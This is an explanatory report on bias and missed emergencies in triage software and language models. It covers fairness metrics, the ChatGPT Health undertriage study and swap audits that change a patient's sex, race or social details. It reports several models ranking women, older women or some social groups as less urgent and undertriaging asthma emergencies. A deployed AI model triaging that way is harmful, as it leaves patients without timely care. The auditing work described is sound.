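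### Patients the model rarely or never saw

A model has little to learn from when a group has few serious cases. Suppose 1,000 past patients reported only nausea and tiredness, and ten of them were having a heart attack. If the model can't tell the ten apart from the rest, it will give all 1,000 a risk of 1%, which is correct on average, and rank them low. More records would help only if they contained something that distinguishes the ten, such as age, diabetes or an early ECG. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* warns that software trained mostly on typical male heart attacks can miss the fatigue, nausea or jaw pain that women often report.

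Developers may also exclude from their data some kinds of patients that the software will later have to rank. The models in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* were developed only on adults who went on to observation or hospital care, but nobody knows at triage who those adults will be. Such data would omit patients whom doctors wrongly sent home, so a model could not learn from those mistakes.

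Patients who leave before seeing a doctor can make the estimated risk too low in two ways. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with weakness are urgent, a risk of 5%, and that a fifth of both the urgent and the non-urgent patients leave. If developers count those who left as having had no critical event, the estimate falls to 40 in 1,000, or 4%. If they drop those patients instead, 40 of the remaining 800 are urgent and the estimate stays at 5%, but it would fall if urgent patients left more often than others. A larger share of urgent cases would be missed in a group whose patients leave more often. These effects follow from arithmetic and have not been shown to have been measured in a triage system.

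### After the system goes live

Even if software misses urgent patients equally often in two groups, staff can make the result unequal. Suppose it ranks 20 urgent patients too low in each group, and nurses correct 10 of those errors in one group but only 4 in the other. That leaves 10 patients ranked too low in the first group and 16 in the second. Alamoudi and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, and note that badly designed explanations can make it worse.

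In the care-management programme, doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

Evidence from triage is harder to interpret. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* examined a nurse telephone line where emergency doctors reviewed the software's recommendations. Among callers who later came to the emergency department, doctors disagreed with the software more often if the caller was younger, female or did not speak English. Disagreement did not differ significantly by race. The software may have served these callers worse, or the doctors may have been less willing to trust its advice about them. Doctors downgraded the software's recommendation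 in three in five of all disagreements, so the result is not evidence of undertriage.

A model can also become less accurate while its code stays the same, because patients, equipment and treatment change. The range across Martin and colleagues' five oximeters shows how much a hospital could alter a model's inputs by switching supplier. If staff treat flagged patients early and prevent their collapse, the new records will show that such patients rarely collapse, and a model retrained on those records may rank them lower. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither example comes from a documented failure of a triage system.

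### What removing sex or race can cure

Removing these details can stop a model from ranking otherwise identical patients differently. When the Bordeaux researchers retrained their model on American records with all mention of sex removed, the gap between men's and women's average predicted levels disappeared.

Removing race from a model's inputs can't repair a bad target, as the care-management software showed. Other inputs, such as past spending, can also carry much of the same information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. At every programme size, the model without past costs, age, sex and race selected more patients with at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, than the model that included them.

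They also derived a condition under which leaving out an input helps. Let Y be the patient's true need, T the training target, Z the doubtful input and X all the other inputs. Covariance, written Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error in predicting Y whenever

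Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(T, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

Suppose that among patients with the same complaint and vital signs, those with private insurance get more tests but are less often critically ill. A model trained to predict the number of tests would be better at finding critical illness if it ignored insurance. Checking for this pattern requires data on true need, which developers usually lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting such data for a small sample.

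Removing race doesn't correct an oximeter's readings, and adding it doesn't fully correct them either, according to *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022). Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings could fix the average error, but their readings are also more widely scattered around the true oxygen levels. The paper concludes that no method of detecting low oxygen from these readings can perform identically for Black and white patients.

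Removing sex from a model's inputs can create undertriage. Suppose that 3% of women and 1% of men with nausea and tiredness are having a heart attack, and that patients are ranked as urgent if their risk is at least 2.5%. A model that uses the patient's sex ranks these women as urgent. If sex is removed and equal numbers of women and men have these symptoms, the model gives them all a risk of 2% and misses all the women's heart attacks.

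A hospital that removes race or sex from the AI system's inputs still needs to record it, because otherwise nobody can compare miss rates between groups. The Johns Hopkins software doesn't use race to make predictions, but its developers check the accuracy of those predictions separately for each group.

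## Why can overall accuracy look good while a group is missed?

Overall accuracy is an average over all patients, so the urgent patients of a small group have little effect on it. Suppose a system ranks 10,000 visits, of which 500 are by critical patients, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. Group B's critical patients then account for only 1% of the visits in the average.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
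|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Ranked urgent | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Ranked low | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 84% |

The system has a specificity of 85%, so it ranks 8,075 of the 9,500 non-critical patients correctly. In total it gets 8,495 visits right, an accuracy of 84.95%. If its developers raised sensitivity for group B to 90%, it would rank only 30 more patients correctly, and accuracy would rise to 85.25%. If the system missed every critical patient in group B, accuracy would still be 84.35%.

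Developers who try to maximise accuracy therefore gain little by helping group B. Raising specificity by one percentage point corrects 95 decisions, over three times as many as closing the gap between the groups. Ranking all 10,000 patients low would be 95% accurate but miss every critical patient.

Overall sensitivity is more informative because it leaves out the non-critical patients, but four-fifths of the critical patients are in group A. A reader who sees only the 84% can't tell whether both groups have that sensitivity or one has a much lower one. The number of missed patients doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 40 in each group.

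### Pairs of patients within and across groups

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is also an average, taken over all pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient. With two groups, there are four kinds of pair, because each patient can come from either group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, showed that the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of pair, weighted by how common that kind is.

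Suppose group A also accounts for 80% of the non-critical patients, and scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the average score is 0 for non-critical patients and 2.2 for critical ones. Both averages are 1.03 lower in group B, perhaps because its patients' vital signs make them look less ill than they are. With a threshold of 0.92, the system has the sensitivities given above and an overall specificity of 85%.

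| Critical patient from | Non-critical patient from | Share of all pairs | Critical patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 64% | 94% |
| Group A | Group B | 16% | 99% |
| Group B | Group A | 16% | 80% |
| Group B | Group B | 4% | 94% |
| Either | Either | 100% | 92% |

Each group has an AUROC of 0.94 when analysed separately, and the overall AUROC is 0.92. A developer could report all three figures without revealing that the system misses 40% of group B's critical patients. The problem is visible only when one compares group B's critical patients with group A's non-critical ones.

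Kallus and Zhou call this cross-group measure the xAUC. xAUC(B, A) is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent patient from group B gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent patient from group A. Anyone with the scores and outcomes can calculate it by counting pairs. For bell-shaped scores,

xAUC(B, A) = Φ((mean of B's urgent − mean of A's non-urgent)/√(sum of the two variances)),

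where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here that is Φ(1.17/√2), or 0.80, while xAUC(A, B) is 0.99.

They also define a version that compares one group's urgent patients with the non-urgent patients of all groups. In the example, this version gives 0.95 for group A and 0.82 for group B. It suits triage because patients in a shared queue compete with patients from every group.

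Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in real data from the Framingham Heart Study. They trained a model to predict which of 4,658 people would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. The AUROC was 0.768 for both men and women. But the model ranked men who developed the disease above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while it ranked women who developed it above men who did not in only 73.7%. A second type of model produced a gap of about the same size.

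Even a group's own AUROC can be misleading. Kallus and Zhou trained another model on data from COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The AUROC was higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). Yet Black defendants who did not reoffend ranked as safer than white defendants who did in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed. Conversely, in the Boston triage data described earlier, the over-80s had a lower AUROC than younger adults but also a lower miss rate.

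A gap in xAUC doesn't prove that a score is wrong. If heart disease is more common in men, a man who stayed healthy may still have deserved a higher score than a woman who fell ill. Kallus and Zhou accept that when the outcome is more common in one group, calling the gap unfair requires a further judgement about which patients ought to face equal odds. They recommend using the xAUC to find possible problems, which other evidence then has to confirm.

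### The ChatGPT Health test

A system can rank patients well and still miss urgent ones if its threshold is too high. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that give a probability for each triage category. The best reached an AUROC of 0.87 for recognising emergencies from a patient's first few answers. But with a permitted error of 5%, it could decide whether there was an emergency for only about half of users. The pooled AUROC in Ashour and colleagues' review also measures ranking, so it doesn't rule out missed emergencies.

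Researchers disagree about whether ranking or the threshold caused the best-known failure of AI triage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it between 9 and 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

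The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. They gave each of these 60 written cases to the tool under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 conversations. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The tool had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

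Three doctors had independently chosen the correct answer for each vignette using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring answers. The main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer. Only four of those 30 vignettes were emergencies, and they covered just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small number, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January.

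| Emergency | Undertriaged, with test results and vital signs | Undertriaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first two rows show the widely reported result that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64). The undertriage rate was only 9% over all 480 answers with a single correct level, so the missed emergencies were hard to see in the overall figure. The 52% is itself an average of two very different rates, 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, and it would fall to 17% if the textbook emergencies were included.

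For every emergency it undertriaged, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the asthma case, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide. The tool's explanations mentioned the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the difficulty was with cases that had an "element of time".

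The result is less certain than the number of conversations suggests. A reviewer pointed out in the study's published peer review file that most of the 16 conditions hardly changed the answers, so the 960 conversations amount to fewer than 960 independent tests. The 64 emergency conversations are closer to four independent cases than to 64. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT, and had said at the launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment".

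### Recovering the weight given to each error

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argued that much of the undertriage came from the way the tool traded one kind of error against the other. They reasoned from a standard result in decision theory. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M the cost of missing an emergency and F the cost of an unnecessary referral. Keeping the patient away from the emergency department has an expected cost of p × M, and referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

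p > F/(F + M).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring a patient is a 1/11 (about 9%) probability of an emergency. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 10/11 (about 91%). Any threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody chose that ratio deliberately.

The researchers gave the vignettes to six language models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department. They then found the probability threshold that best reproduced each model's decisions, and calculated how bad a missed emergency was, relative to an unnecessary referral, according to that threshold. A model that refers patients once its estimate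 exceeds 20%, for example, acts as if a missed emergency were four times as bad. Most models' decisions matched such a threshold rule in 80% to 100% of cases.

The main analysis used 576 of the 960 cases, 64 of which were emergencies. The models' probabilities ranked these cases very well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Without special instructions, the models from other families caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

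The researchers next told each model how much worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Stating that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught by "roughly 50%", without adding unnecessary referrals. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they reasoned before answering. Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but by less than instructed, and the smallest models hardly responded when reasoning was off.

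Yamin and colleagues concluded that an unstated preference against referral could explain much of the undertriage. This is plausible, but their figures suggest that a high referral threshold was not the main cause. A tool that ranked patients well but had a high threshold would have had very few false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.95 is enough to catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A threshold high enough to catch only 48% would give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. ChatGPT Health missed that many emergencies, but its false-alarm rate was much higher than 1%.

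The improvement in GPT-5-mini supports the same conclusion, because lowering a threshold normally adds false alarms. Stating the ratio seems to have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than expected from GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have applied one consistent weighting.

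They could not test this directly because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues used is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. The comparison also changed the question from a choice of four letters to yes or no.

The high AUROCs also warrant some caution because they rest on the same four emergency vignettes, and the main analysis left out the 384 cases in which the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Counting those cases as emergencies and adding the textbook cases lowered the AUROCs to between 0.88 and 0.94. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, which distorts the recovered cost ratios. If a model gives a 5% probability to patients whose true risk is 50%, and refers everyone above that point, it will seem to treat a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a false alarm,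 although its decisions treat the two errors as equally bad.

The experiment shows that a hospital should not leave the weighting to the model, because without instructions the implied ratios differed between models and even between settings of the same model. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital choose a ratio, have clinicians review a sample of local cases, and set the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of errors on those cases. This works even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as it ranks the cases well. A single threshold chosen this way can still be wrong for a small group, because the larger group supplies most of the cases.

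### How the form of the answer changed the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health. They varied the wording of the cases (original or in a patient's own style) and the answer format (a letter or ordinary prose). Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted all the prose answers into letters.

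| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points while undertriage of the emergencies tripled. The four emergencies make up only a fifteenth of the vignettes, so even a large change in how the models handled them hardly affected overall accuracy.

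A high undertriage rate does not necessarily mean the advice was dangerous. Every prose answer counted as undertriage was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", but many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or symptoms got worse. The four-letter scale has no category for such advice. A doctor who checked two such answers considered them safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all. If the doctor is right, most of the 52% reflects a disputed reference standard.

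Free-text answers sometimes made a model look better. In an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that the models gave separate answers in each format, so the differences reflect changes in both the advice and its scoring. A test of AI triage should therefore use the format in which patients or nurses will receive the advice.

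### Calibration and unequal miss rates

Calibration is a more sensitive check than the AUROC, but only if researchers examine each group separately. In the example of groups A and B, 5% of patients in each group are critical. Suppose the developers convert the scores into risks that are correct on average over all patients. The system then shows a risk of 5% at the threshold, but the true risk at that score is 3% in group A and 25% in group B.

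The same threshold thus gives missed critical patients different weight in the two groups. At 5%, the hospital believes it is treating a missed critical patient as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but in effect it uses a ratio of about 28 to 1 for group A and 3 to 1 for group B.

Correcting the calibration would equalise the two groups' miss rates in this example because critical illness is equally common in both, but it would not do so in general. In the next example, 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients each get a risk score of either 5% or 40%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the system ranks patients as urgent if their score is at least 20%.

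| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 40% risk, ranked urgent | 500 | 100 |
| Critical patients among them | 200 | 40 |
| Patients with a 5% risk, ranked low | 500 | 900 |
| Critical patients among them | 25 | 45 |
| All critical patients | 225 | 85 |
| Miss rate | 11% | 53% |
| Non-critical patients ranked urgent | 39% | 7% |

The system misses over half of the critically ill younger patients, although no score is wrong. Critical illness is rarer in younger patients, so a larger share of their cases occurs among people who look low-risk.

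Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general rule while studying COMPAS. Let p be the share of a group that is urgent (its base rate), m its miss rate and v the share of patients ranked urgent who really are urgent. Out of N patients, pN are urgent and the system catches pN(1 − m) of them. For each urgent patient it catches, it also ranks (1 − v)/v non-urgent patients as urgent. Dividing these false alarms by the (1 − p)N non-urgent patients gives the false-alarm rate:

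false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

In the table, v is 40% for both groups. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.290 × 1.5 × 0.889 = 39% for older patients and 0.093 × 1.5 × 0.471 = 7% for younger ones. If two groups have the same v but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their miss rates can be equal only if their false-alarm rates differ, unless the system makes no false alarms. COMPAS is an example, because its scores were roughly calibrated while 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Chouldechova also notes that v itself can differ between groups when a score is calibrated, since one group may have more patients far above the threshold.

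A hospital could catch the 45 missed younger patients by ranking everyone in their group as urgent. That would add 900 people to the urgent queue, of whom 855 are not critical. It would also give a younger patient with a 5% risk priority over an older patient with the same risk. Better information, such as an early blood test that separates the 45 from the other 855, would reduce the miss rate without that trade-off.

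An unequal miss rate is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the score is faulty. The group that is worse off by miss rate can be better off by calibration. In Boston, younger adults had the higher miss rate, but patients over 80 were at higher risk than younger adults given the same rank.

### What to report for each group

A reader could see most of these problems from four figures per group, which the table shows for groups A and B. The waiting times come from the earlier queue formulas, assuming that all patients take equally long to treat, the total load is 0.9 and W0 is 10 minutes.

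| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical patients | 400 | 100 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 10% (7% to 13%) | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| True risk where the system shows 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Average wait of critical patients | 23 minutes | 55 minutes |

The number of urgent cases matters more than the number of visits, because only urgent patients can be missed. That number should count separate patients or vignettes, so sixteen versions of one asthma case count as one.

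The miss rate should be calculated at the threshold the hospital uses, and the report should name the reference standard. The interval around the miss rate shows how far chance could have moved it, and for small groups it may be too wide to support a conclusion. The report should also give the false-alarm rate, since a system can lower any group's miss rate by ranking more of that group as urgent.

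The most useful calibration check compares predicted and observed risk near the threshold, where a small error changes a patient's rank. Across the whole group, the average predicted risk can match the average observed risk even when the system underestimates high risks and overestimates low ones.

Waiting time should run from arrival until a clinician begins treatment, and cover only urgent patients. It includes delays that the other three figures leave out, such as staff passing over a patient the system ranked correctly. The report should give the longest waits as well as the average, because group B's average of 55 minutes combines 60 patients who waited about 12 minutes with 40 who waited about two hours.

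## What do tests that change only a patient's description show?

A swap test checks whether a system ranks the same patient differently when one detail of the description changes. Papers call it a counterfactual test. To test for sex, researchers do the following:

1. Take the triage record of a real patient, or write a realistic one, leaving out conditions that only one sex can have.
2. Make a second version that changes the sex, the pronouns and the first name, and nothing else.
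3. Have the system rank both versions, and repeat this for many patients.
4. Count the pairs in which the two ranks differ (flips), and note which version got the less urgent rank.
5. Rank some unchanged records a second time, and count how often the answer changes anyway.

The same steps work for race, age or the wording of a note. The last step is necessary because language models often give different answers to identical text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a clinical AI agent. Two runs of the same text led to different decisions 8.7% of the time, averaged over six kinds of decision. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Switching off random sampling removed the disagreement in three of four models run locally, but an externally hosted model still gave different decisions for the same text.

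### Separating an effect from noise

The obvious correction is to subtract the rerun rate from the flip rate, but the remainder can make a real effect look tiny. Suppose a model gives a borderline patient level 2 in 60% of runs when the record describes a man, and in 50% of runs when it describes a woman. Two runs of the man's record disagree 48% of the time, and two runs of the woman's record 50% of the time. One run of each disagrees 50% of the time, only one point above the average rerun rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general rule:

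expected flip rate = average rerun rate + d²,

where d is the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.1. A flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore not evidence that a system treats the two groups alike.

The direction of the flips is more informative. In the example, the woman gets the lower rank in 30% of pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and the man in 20% (0.4 × 0.5). The difference of 10 percentage points is the whole effect, because random disagreement adds equally to both figures.

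Models may also react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and one model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1% of answers. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical decisions against a baseline of this kind, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about the number expected by chance at a 5% false-positive rate. The method can find real effects, since it detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. Some newer audits include such checks. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the rerun rate and the smallest effect it could have detected alongside its estimates.

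### EQUITRIAGE

*EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) applied the swap test to patients' sex in emergency triage. It used 9,368 cases from emergency records in Boston, keeping the patients' real ages, complaints, vital signs and drugs. The records contained no names, so the researchers added first names that fitted each patient's sex and race. They also made an opposite-sex version of 9,346 cases. Five models ranked every version under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 evaluations.

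In the table, the ratio is the number of flips that ranked the woman lower divided by the number that ranked the man lower. The net difference, calculated from the first two columns, is how much more often the woman got the lower rank.

| Model | Flips | Ratio (95% interval) | Net difference | Flips with name, age and sex hidden | Flips with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 points | 11.9% | 57.5% |
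| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 points | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 points | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 points | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 points | 63.5% | 63.9% |

The paper concludes that all five models respond to sex by more than random variation, because every flip rate exceeded the 5% threshold the researchers had set in advance. But they measured the rerun rate only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 records changed level. The fifth column suggests that other models were much noisier. It shows flip rates with the name, age and sex removed, which should make the two versions of a record identical, so these flips are probably mostly noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, these rates were similar to or higher than the rates when the patient's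 sex was included, so their flip rates are weak evidence of any reaction to sex.

The evidence of bias in DeepSeek is that its flips mostly went against women. It ranked the woman lower in about 8.2% of pairs and the man lower in about 3.8%. Replacing a name with another of the same sex and race flipped 9.9% of its answers, but almost equally in both directions. Nemotron flipped so many answers that its net effect, which is against men, is about as large as Gemini's, even though its ratio is close to even.

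DeepSeek's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it ranked the woman lower in 91 flips and the man lower in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Gemini showed no bias against women under 45 but had a ratio of 2.13 for patients aged 65 and over. In heart attack deaths, the gap between women and men is instead widest among the young, so an audit that looked only for known human biases could miss Gemini's bias against older women.

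### Hiding details and asking for reasoning

Hiding the patient's name, age and sex brought DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00. Identical texts should produce that ratio, so the effect on agreement with the nurses' levels is more informative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement fell from 0.60 to 0.58 for Gemini, from 0.54 to 0.45 for DeepSeek and from 0.44 to 0.21 for Nemotron. Some of this drop may come from removing age, which is relevant to urgency.

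When the researchers hid only the name and sex, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, and they attributed the remaining bias to age. That conclusion does not follow, because both versions of a patient have the same age. The experiment used the original record for comparison, which still stated the patient's sex, and this could explain the remaining bias.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio to 1.10 without reducing agreement, but barely changed DeepSeek's ratio. The same instruction roughly tripled or quadrupled the flip rate for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano.

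Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with the nurses in all five models. DeepSeek's net difference rose from 4.4 to about 8.6 points because it flipped more often, even though its ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35. Gemini's ratio fell to exactly 1.00 because it put 93% of all patients at level 1, and a system that gives everyone the same rank passes any swap test.

### Auditing nurses through a model

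In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), researchers in Bordeaux, trained language models to imitate triage nurses and tested whether changing only a patient's sex changed the models' severity ratings. They used models because a hospital cannot show its nurses the same real patient as both a man and a woman. They took the idea from tests for discrimination in hiring. The models gave women lower severity ratings than men with otherwise identical records. The gap was wider when patients reported more pain and narrower when the nurse had more experience.

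The follow-up study, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model on half of 144,888 visits and tested it on the other half. A second model rewrote the records to change the patient's sex. Two reviewers checked 750 of these rewrites and found none that altered the clinical facts beyond minor slips. The net difference against women was 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux and 2.2 when the researchers repeated the test with Boston records. *EQUITRIAGE* calls its own effects substantially larger, but it compares ratios with percentage points. In percentage points, Gemini's difference of 1.7 lies between the Bordeaux and Boston results, and only DeepSeek's is larger.

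The study also shows that an incomplete edit can mislead. Changing every mention of sex flipped 8.4% of the Bordeaux ranks. Changing only the sex field, while the notes still described the original sex, flipped 31.9% and tended to move patients of both sexes to less urgent levels. Changing only the notes moved patients of both sexes towards more urgent levels. The researchers suggest that the field and the notes influence the model in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that the model was reacting to contradictory records.

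The result is stronger evidence about the model than about the nurses. The model agreed with the recorded levels about as well as nurses agree with one another, but training can exaggerate a weak pattern. If the 1.1-point difference held across all emergency visits in France, it would mean about 110,000 additional lower rankings for women each year, though the researchers say this figure should carry little practical weight. They propose asking clinicians to triage the original and swapped notes without knowing the patients' real sex. This would test only how clinicians read the notes. If nurses write down women's symptoms differently, both versions contain the same distortion.

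### Race, sex and social circumstances

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, made 12 versions of each patient, combining two sexes with six racial groups. After dropping incomplete records, they had seven models rank about 190 patients. The largest gaps appeared in combinations of sex and race. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for the same clinical details.

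In Lee and colleagues' table, white men were the lowest-priority group in only three of the seven models, including one tie, although the paper says this was true of all of them. The table also shows no significant bias for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, although the paper reports it in every model. Three models ranked women as significantly more urgent than men, and none did the reverse. A finding about one model evidently does not apply to another.

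In Lee and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning reduced the differences between groups, though some remained significant. This result may differ from that of *EQUITRIAGE* because their step-by-step instructions added detailed triage guidelines. They also compared average triage levels, in which random flips largely cancel out.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten freely available models on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one line about the child's background to each record and told the models to ignore such information. Before making this change, they ran each model five times on the original records and excluded one that gave the same answer all five times for fewer than 4% of the children.

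Among the rest, the share of ranks that changed ranged from 5% to 41%. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably lowered this share, and a medical model with 27 billion parameters had the highest. The table shows how often some of the added lines changed children's ranks when the model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model.

| Line added to the record | Moved to a less urgent level | Moved to a more urgent level |
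|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14% | 5% |
| Needs an interpreter | 9% | 17% |
| Stable housing | 18% | 1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 3% | 16% |
| Commercial insurance | 18% | 1% |
| No insurance | 14% | 5% |

Adding the line about speaking English moved one child in seven down, though speaking English is hardly a reason to wait longer. Some of these changes are probably reactions to any added reassurance, or to any added text. It is fairer to compare the two lines on the same subject, and in each of those comparisons the model treated the disadvantaged child as more urgent. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues found a similar tendency in nine models, which directed patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often than the comparison group. When only the patient's description differs, several models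 therefore lean the opposite way from the nurses in the American studies of race.

The steadiest of the ten models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on triage cases. They also inserted real danger signs to check that it wasn't ignoring everything they added. It moved every child who was "actively seizing" to a more urgent level, and 93% of those with severe breathing difficulty. This check helps avoid mistaking an unresponsive model for a fair one. But nurses had assigned most of the triage levels in the model's training data, so its steadiness isn't evidence that it finds the patients nurses miss.

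### Indirect details and stigmatising words

Models can also react to details that differ between groups without naming the groups. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added 32 such details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form, to 220 emergency records. For three-quarters of the details, GPT-4o-mini gave the two forms significantly different average triage levels. Some details moved the level in the same direction in both forms, as if the topic mattered more than whether the detail was favourable.

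One of the details was arrival by ambulance, which led the model to rate patients as more urgent. White patients at the hospital were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to come by ambulance, so this would favour White patients. The higher rating may still be partly correct, because nurses in the Kaiser study undertriaged ambulance patients slightly more often than others, which suggests that such patients deserve some extra caution. Several of Zhang's other details, such as leaving hospital within the past two weeks, could also matter medically.

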